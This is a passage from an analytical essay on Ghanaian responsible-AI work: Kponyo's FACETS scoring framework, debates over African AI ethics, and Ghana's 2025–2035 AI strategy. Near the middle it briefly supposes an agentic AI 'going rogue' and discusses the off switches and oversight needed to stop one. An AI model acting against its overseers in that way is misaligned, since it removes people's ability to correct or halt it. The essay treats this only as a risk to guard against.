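On 24 January 2023, Kponyo's colleague Henry Nunoo-Mensah demonstrated FACETS on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than two months before. RAIL scheduled ninety minutes for the talk and demonstration, according to its notice for the session, *Quantitative Approach to Measuring Responsible AI* (2023). RAIL's report says Nunoo-Mensah went through the four stages step by step but does not give the result.

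An outside assessor could judge much of ChatGPT's deployment by using it. But the envision, data and model stages carry 75% of the weight, and OpenAI had not published the training data or a full record of its design decisions. To score those stages, the assessor would have had to rely on OpenAI's public statements or guess.

Developers can answer such questions about their own projects, but they have a reason to score those projects generously. The workshop report describes FACETS as a set of questions developers use to assess their own work. According to RAIL's *FACET Framework*, the AI4D labs were to score their own innovations and use the results to improve the method. This is a sensible way to find confusing questions, but it does not show that the scores are accurate.

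Validating FACETS would mean having independent assessors score the same projects to see whether they roughly agree, and checking whether projects with low scores go on to cause more complaints or harm. RAIL's accounts include neither test. But Kponyo has invited scrutiny, asking as many labs as possible to use the framework and "give us feedback", as MyJoyOnline reported. At the workshop, he and his two co-facilitators discussed adding a gender evaluation. Its absence is notable because the lab gives priority to training women.

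Kponyo argues that "a quantitative measure limits subjectivity in evaluating AI solutions". "Limits" is defensible, because fixed questions make assessors consider things they might otherwise skip and make their disagreements visible. But he goes too far when he says that FACETS gives an "objective and fair assessment", because someone chose the weights, and that choice can decide which project wins. For example, one project might score 90 for envision and 50 for data, and another 50 for envision and 90 for data, with both scoring 70 for model and deployment. The first wins by 72 to 68 under the FACETS weights, but it would lose by the same margin if data counted for 30% and envision for 20%.

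Other tools have more modest aims or record more of the reasoning. In *Responsible AI Framework for Data Science Practitioners* (2023), Pelonomi Moiloa of Lelapa AI, a South African company, describes its framework as a "self check" for people who work with data. GIZ's *Responsible AI Assessments Part A* (2024) introduces a method, developed with experts from sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific, that pairs a quantitative guide with a qualitative one. The written answers let readers see why a project scored badly and disagree with the assessment.

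### Should the principles themselves change?

FACETS changes who writes the test but keeps the values mostly the same. In a chapter of the book by Corrigan and colleagues, Goffi calls for a much bigger change. Goffi argues that Western governments and companies wrote most AI ethics codes, that the codes probably serve Western interests, and that they present Western concerns as universal. Goffi says Africa "should bring its own seat and table" rather than wait for a seat at the existing one, and considers it "a risky bet" even to adjust Western standards to African needs, which is roughly what Kponyo does.

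Goffi's main example is privacy. The chapter cites the view that Ubuntu favours openness towards the group over individual privacy, and that an African approach would protect collective rights. Such rights could help where rules about personal data fall short. For example, a company could use anonymous health records to raise insurance prices for a whole village without identifying anyone, and those rules might not stop it. But the partner-violence app is a strong argument against giving up individual privacy, because openness towards the group could expose a victim to the person she is hiding from. Collective rights therefore make more sense as an addition to individual privacy than as a replacement for it.

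The chapter is also less convincing about who would agree to the new principles. Goffi stresses that Africa has some 3,000 tribes and up to 2,000 languages, yet expects African actors to agree on a compromise more easily than they could adapt a foreign framework. If cultural difference is a reason for Ghanaians to reject a European code, it may also be a reason for the Ga people of Accra to reject a continental one.

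Laud Ammah and Christoph Lütge founded RAIN-Africa with Kponyo. In *AI4people* (2024), they and their colleagues focus on Ga thought. They take the prayer from the ceremony at which a Ga family first brings a baby out of the house, and treat AI as another newcomer to society. They compare the prayer with the five principles of AI4People, a 2018 European framework: beneficence, non-maleficence, justice, explicability and autonomy.

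They find a close match on the first four. "May we find water when we sink a well", for instance, expresses the hope that a newcomer will benefit everyone. The evidence for the match is weak, because the lines are general enough to fit many principles. The authors use the same line, about kinsmen providing for the child, when discussing non-maleficence, explicability and autonomy. They also worked from existing literature and did not ask Ga people about AI. Lütge had co-written the European framework.

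The conflict they find over autonomy is more interesting. AI4People holds that "individuals have a right to make decisions for themselves", while the Ga, on the authors' reading, decide jointly or turn to kinsmen for guidance. A hospital that took this seriously might design its consent process around a family conversation instead of one patient's signature. It would still need a rule for patients who disagree with their families. The authors do not reject the European framework, but they want it critically examined before anyone applies it in Ga society.

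In *Whose responsibility?*, a broader review, Eke, Nkwo and colleagues (2026) cover 63 works on responsible AI in Africa. They regard the dominant version of responsible AI as one region's tradition that others have come to treat as universal. They argue for several traditions side by side, rather than an African version in its place. They also think criticism is not enough and that African scholars should now build something. Because they selected academic works by African scholars on this subject, the review is good evidence of what those scholars argue but little evidence of how many Africans agree.

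### The case for shared standards

At Georgia Tech and again in January 2023, Kponyo called for an agreed, standardised framework to compare AI systems globally, which is something Eke and colleagues distrust. So although FACETS has African authors, it is meant to apply worldwide.

A common standard would help a Ghanaian hospital compare foreign software with the alternatives, and it would let a Ghanaian company that sells abroad pass one test instead of many. Large companies may ignore the rules of one small market, but a standard shared by many countries would be harder to avoid. It would also make double standards easier to spot, such as when a company asks Europeans for consent to use their voices but takes recordings from Ghanaians without asking. The UN forum's summary also records a need for global rules on transparency, non-discrimination, explainability and data protection.

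Universal standards can often respect local differences, though Goffi thinks that asking for both leads to a dead end. For example, a global rule could require developers to publish a speech recogniser's error rate for each main group of speakers in a country, and let each country name the groups. Ghana and Kenya would list different accents, but both could hold the same company to the rule.

This works when people agree on the value and differ only in their circumstances. It does not settle a dispute over autonomy, such as whether the patient or the family should decide. Kponyo has not said how he would resolve such a dispute, and averaging the two answers into a FACETS score would only hide the disagreement.

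## African-led rules: self-regulation, Ghana's strategy and the reception

A developer whose project receives a red badge under FACETS can still release it, because RAIL has no power to stop anyone. Kponyo changed his position on whether somebody should have that power. He preferred self-regulation in 2023 but asked for guardrails and an off switch in 2025.

### The Kigali remarks

In Kigali, Rwanda, Kponyo said he would "prefer we self-regulate rather than to be regulated by an external body", MyJoyOnline reported. He feared that outside control would stifle creativity and get in the way of AI's benefits. The article is undated, but it places him at the first Africa AI conference, which ran from 12 to 14 June 2023, according to RAIL KNUST.

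The "external" body Kponyo did not want was probably a Ghanaian one, external only to the people who build AI. Although he often argues for African solutions, he almost certainly didn't mean "foreign" here, because he was responding to a motion in Ghana's own Parliament. On 7 June, days before the conference, MPs had called for laws on AI, and Haruna Iddrisu, the member for Tamale South, had proposed an Artificial Intelligence Council, according to Konkrumah's *Parliament discusses Artificial Intelligence*.

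He also argued that lawmakers should first understand how developers make an AI system, from the first idea to deployment. This is a better argument than the one about creativity. A law that required a licence for every AI system, for instance, would burden a student's crop app as much as a bank's lending software. But lawmakers who know too little can be taught, so their lack of knowledge doesn't justify leaving developers alone for good. According to an undated MyJoyOnline report, Kponyo helped to teach them at a residential course for Parliament's communications committee, run by Ghana's Data Protection Commission with GIZ. There he called for a national strategy and an AI council, though the report doesn't say what powers he wanted the council to have.

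Some young technologists criticized Parliament more harshly. Mohammed Kamaldeen Fuseini, an IT specialist, told the German broadcaster DW that the push for regulation was "backward thinking". Kponyo still wanted developers to apply principles at every stage, and he offered RAIL's scoring framework as a way to do so.

Kponyo's preference for self-regulation is hard to reconcile with his call for African leadership. Foreign companies make most of the chatbots that Ghanaians use, so self-regulation would let those companies write the rules for Ghanaian users. A Ghanaian AI council would give Ghanaians more say. Self-regulation makes more sense for small local teams, which can't afford lawyers, but it would still leave the decision to run a safety test with the developers most tempted to skip it.

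### Guardrails and an off switch

By April 2025 Kponyo was speaking for a government plan. At a consultation in Kumasi that month, he announced plans for a Responsible AI Office that would, in KNUST's paraphrase, ensure compliance with ethical standards. At another consultation, for the judiciary, he stressed human oversight after legal experts had warned against unregulated AI.

Kponyo went further in October 2025, at a pan-African AI conference he co-chaired at KNUST. He was worried that governments were handing decisions to AI, and said some had even made AI systems cabinet ministers. He called for guardrails, constant human oversight and "safeguards to pull the plug should an agentic AI go rogue", according to The Spectator's *Africa Must Not Surrender Its Humanity to Machines*. Agentic AI carries out tasks, such as sending payments or changing records, instead of only answering questions.

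Shutting down an AI system takes more than a rule that allows it. If a ministry in Accra used an agent to approve invoices, and the model ran on a company's servers in America, the ministry could cancel the agent's passwords and stop the payments, but it couldn't switch off the model for anyone else. Its staff would also have to notice when the agent goes wrong and still know how to process invoices by hand. Kponyo doesn't discuss these difficulties in his reported remarks, although they strengthen his case for computing capacity in Africa.

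Kponyo has not said who should do the overseeing, so it is unclear whether he changed his mind. The two positions can fit together if developers check their own products while the state coordinates the field and keeps people in charge of its own use of AI, which was his main worry in October. The strategy he presented in draft mostly follows that division. The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, recommends a "soft guideline-based regulatory approach to avoid stifling innovation", which is close to what he said in Kigali, and suggests free self-assessment tools for developers.

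In the same document, the ministry also proposes stricter measures, including legal tools for auditing and certifying AI systems and a national AI office with authority over incident reporting. It lists RAIL among the bodies responsible for setting up that office. If Kponyo agreed to this, his position has shifted somewhat since Kigali, because a developer that must report incidents no longer regulates only itself. Still, his own words are better read as describing a division of labour than a change of position. He is not known to have withdrawn his preference for self-regulation, or to have asked for fines, licences or bans.

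### What Ghana adopted

President John Dramani Mahama launched the strategy in Accra on 24 April 2026. The text, dated December 2025, grew out of the *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023) from the previous government's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation, and repeats whole paragraphs of it.

| | 2023 version | Version launched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023–2033 | 2025–2035 |
| Lead body | Responsible AI Office | Responsible AI Authority |
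| Foreign models for that body | Singapore, Egypt, United Kingdom | The same three |
| "AI Ready Ghana" training | Yes | Yes |
| Key recommendation to fund Ghanaian datasets | No | Yes, with a target of 1 trillion tokens |
| Key recommendation on disabled people | No | Yes |
| RAIL's role | One of many bodies consulted | Helped to facilitate the work |

At the launch Mahama promised a "Responsible Artificial Intelligence Office", MyJoyOnline reported, but the strategy mostly calls it an Authority. It would mainly coordinate, bringing ministries, companies and universities together, reviewing progress every quarter and taking part in international forums. The ministry wants it to be independent and suggests that the Data Protection Commission house it at first. But elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry places a "National AI Office" under its own control and doesn't explain how the two relate.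 An independent authority could criticise the ministry's AI projects more freely than an office that answers to the minister.

The strategy's best-known target is one trillion tokens of data by 2030. Its phrase for this data is "Ghanaian datasets", from fields such as health, agriculture and education, so English records from a clinic in Tamale would count. MyJoyOnline's *How September's Pan-African AI Summit amplifies Ghana's AI ambitions* (2026) instead describes the data as Ghanaian-language.

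Masakhane's language hub plans to collect 25,000 hours of speech, which would come to about 225 million words at 150 words a minute. Even at three tokens a word, that is less than a thousandth of the trillion-token target. Officials under pressure to reach the target could do so most easily with English text, which would do little to improve speech recognition in Dagbani.

The ministry would reserve 80% of the data for people who prove with a national identity card that they are Ghanaian. The rule responds to the worry that open datasets would mainly benefit foreign companies. It would be hard to enforce, because a Ghanaian employee of a foreign company could still download the data. It would also shut out researchers in Senegal, where RAIL has a satellite lab, and keep most of the data out of the foreign models that Ghanaians already use.

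Some other targets are not credible. The ministry wants Ghana's energy capacity to grow by half to one order of magnitude a year, which means multiplying it by roughly three to ten annually. Even at the lower rate, capacity would be 10,000 times greater in 2035 than in 2027.

### Enforcement and progress since the launch

Enforceable rules may come sooner from data protection law than from the new Office. Ghana has had a Data Protection Act since 2012, but the ministry admits in the strategy that compliance and enforcement are low. The ministry wants to turn the Data Protection Commission into an authority with offices in all 16 regions. On 2 March 2026 the minister announced a bill that would bring AI systems, automated decisions and deepfakes under legal oversight, according to Telecoms Chamber's *Ghana to Regulate AI and Deepfakes Under New Data Protection Bill*.

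A data protection law does little without an agency to enforce it. According to an older count that MyJoyOnline reported alongside Kponyo's remarks on privacy, 36 of 55 African countries had data protection laws, but only 24 had agencies to enforce them.

Foreign firms are harder to regulate. Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's Data Protection Commission, argued in September 2026 that regulation has real effects only when a company is established in the country, according to AIthropology Lab's *Radar — Accra and the struggle to build African AI* (2026). A fine has little effect on a firm with no office or bank account in Ghana. Kavaarpuo suggested that governments use their contracts as leverage by buying only systems they can audit and replace.

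At the launch, the government promised $250 million for a computing centre and $20 million for the first years of implementation, according to Modern Ghana's *President Mahama Launches Ghana’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2035* (2026). By the end of July it had also committed to a ten-year delivery framework with annual milestones, according to B&FT's *Nat’l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the Office or Authority had opened. The strategy calls for it to open within the first year, so the deadline is April 2027 if that year began at the launch.

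The Ghanaian state is already using AI. In February 2026 the Ghana Revenue Authority introduced software at the port of Tema that compares the values importers declare with world prices and flags suspicious ones. Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng writes in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026) that customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks. The software may not account for the whole increase, since the volume of trade could also have changed. Honest traders whose goods are flagged need a way to appeal, ideally to someone other than customs officers who gain from higher revenue.

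### Kponyo's influence and the reception

KNUST's profile traces "the heartbeat of this journey" to Kponyo and credits his speeches with guiding the national conversation on AI. The dates don't fully support this. He called for a national strategy in March 2022, but the government's steering committee held a workshop that same month to define the strategy's mission. The profile presents the Responsible AI Office and the "AI Ready Ghana" programme as his proposals of April 2025, but both were in the 2023 version of the strategy. According to University College Dublin, Rwanda had also set up or planned such an office.

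The outside evidence for his lab's part is much stronger. Mahama named RAIL among the strategy's contributors, and Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations lists it among the partners for carrying the strategy out. The changes between the two versions are also consistent with his influence, since the new key recommendations on datasets, local languages and disabled people match themes he had pressed for years and appeared once RAIL had a larger role. But UNESCO, the language group Ghana NLP and the company minoHealth AI Labs also contributed and could have wanted the same things, and no known outside source credits his speeches.

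His invitations to address ECOSOC and the UN's science forum in May 2025 show that the organisers valued his experience, but they don't show that governments adopted his views. Press coverage is friendly and often repeats his lab's own text. There is no known published rebuttal that names him, but this is weak evidence in his favour because he has published little that a critic could answer point by point.

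The strategy has drawn more criticism. Tech Labari's *Ghana’s National AI Strategy Looks Great On Paper* argues that the strategy's success will depend on execution. The main American business group in Ghana has asked for clearer rules, according to NewsGhana's *AmCham Presses For Clearer AI Rules, Minister Wants Results*. Soft guidelines evidently don't suit every company, perhaps because firms can plan more easily under strict rules than vague ones.

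In August 2026, Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues published *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, a critique of how Ghana's strategy treats education. They examined the strategy under six headings, including teachers' agency, language and culture, and the protection of learners. They found it strong on AI literacy, youth skills and local-language data but weak on what should happen in schools. For example, it gives teachers little guidance on assessment or disclosure when a pupil hands in an essay written by a chatbot. Other countries' strategies have a similar weakness. An earlier analysis of 24 national strategies, which they cite, found that most focused more on producing AI workers than on how AI changes teaching.

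Nyaaba and colleagues also noticed unlabelled pictures that look AI-generated, and a vision and mission that differ between a diagram and the text. In one place the vision statement, titled "Ghana 2035", describes a transformed society "By 2033", a date left over from the earlier version. Their study covers only the document, so it can't show what schools will do, but it is relevant to Kponyo's principle that users should be involved from the design stage. The ministry thanks more than forty experts, "primarily entrepreneurs, engineers, policymakers, and traditional leaders", but names no teachers' organisation in its acknowledgements.

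### Digital dependence

Isaac Wiafe, a professor of information technology at the University of Ghana, called his inaugural lecture "Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana". According to the University of Ghana's *AI Must Serve Ghana's Development rather than Deepen Digital Dependence*, published in July 2026, he argued that Ghana has repeatedly adopted digital technologies without capturing their full value, and that AI could deepen its digital dependence. His remedies, which are close to Kponyo's, are local data, trained people, shared computing and stronger university research.

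Wiafe's flood example shows a gap in Kponyo's argument. Developers could train a flood warning system on Ghanaian rainfall data and design it with the residents of Accra, but people would still drown if no official acted on the warning. Wiafe also studied minibus drivers, hairdressers, food vendors and other informal workers. Many had heard of AI, but very few understood how it could help their businesses. Developers who wanted to design tools with these workers would first have to teach them what a tool might do, which fits Kponyo's call in Munich for public education.

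People across the continent are making similar arguments. Melody Musoni, a policy officer at the Brussels think tank ECDPM, wants Africans to be "standard-makers, not standard-takers", as quoted in African Business' *Global AI Summit on Africa* (2025). The African Union adopted a non-binding continental AI strategy in 2024 to guide its members. Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u write in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled draft AI laws. The article has a subtitle warning that copying the European model won't work.

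Common African rules are most advanced in less prominent areas, such as data transfers between countries. Kavaarpuo chairs a working group of African data protection authorities that is drafting a model for keeping data legally protected when it crosses borders. With standard contract terms, a Ghanaian hospital could share scans with a Kenyan lab without negotiating each safeguard from scratch.

The 2025 paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an African AI safety institute. Such a body could test whether an agent stops when told to, and Kponyo's demand for an off switch requires somebody to do that testing. Who should do it is still an open question in Ghana, where a B&FT newspaper column of 1 December 2026 was titled *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?*

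### Foreign money and African leadership

RAIL's founding grant came from IDRC, Canada's development research agency, and GIZ, according to TrustAI Deep Indaba's *Keynote Announcement*. Sweden's aid agency co-funded the first phase of the AI4D programme, and Britain's Foreign Office joined IDRC in a later phase. The French embassy also supports RAIL, according to RAIL KNUST's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo Champions Responsible AI at Tech in Ghana Event*. Ghana MMA's *French Ambassador urges Ghana, Africa to take active role* (2026) reported that the French ambassador urged Africans in November 2026 to take an active role in shaping AI rules.

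Foreign organisations also helped to write Ghana's strategy. GIZ and the British High Commission supported it, and The Future Society, an American non-profit, led the policy analysis. The Future Society's director of AI governance told the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2022) that the group had led the development of three African national strategies. The planned Authority is modelled on offices in Singapore, Egypt and Britain, of which only Egypt's is African. The ministry copied the name of Britain's Office for AI from the 2023 version of the strategy into the new one, although the office was no longer a separate body by then.

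Kponyo would probably reply that partnership need not mean control. Ghana can borrow the design of an office from Singapore and still choose its staff, powers and priorities. The funders also take this view, and IDRC's *Kigali roundtable spotlights responsible artificial intelligence for development partnerships* (2025) describes the work that AI4D supports as "African-led". But the funders have an interest in saying so, and a better test is whether Africans can depart from their partners' wishes.

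The strategy offers some evidence of this. The key recommendations of the 2023 version did not include reserving most of the data for Ghanaians or building GhanaChat, a planned language model meant to keep officials from sending confidential information to foreign systems. Foreign donors are unlikely to have asked for either. The impossible energy target was also new, so local control does not guarantee a better plan.

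Influence is harder to trace inside RAIL. Kponyo presents the lab's focus on women as its own priority, but it also appears in the funder's project description, IDRC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Lab*. The description doesn't show who proposed it, and both sides may have wanted it. The clearest risk comes when a grant ends. The ministry lists the short life of donor-funded projects among the threats to AI in Ghana, and Kponyo shares this worry.
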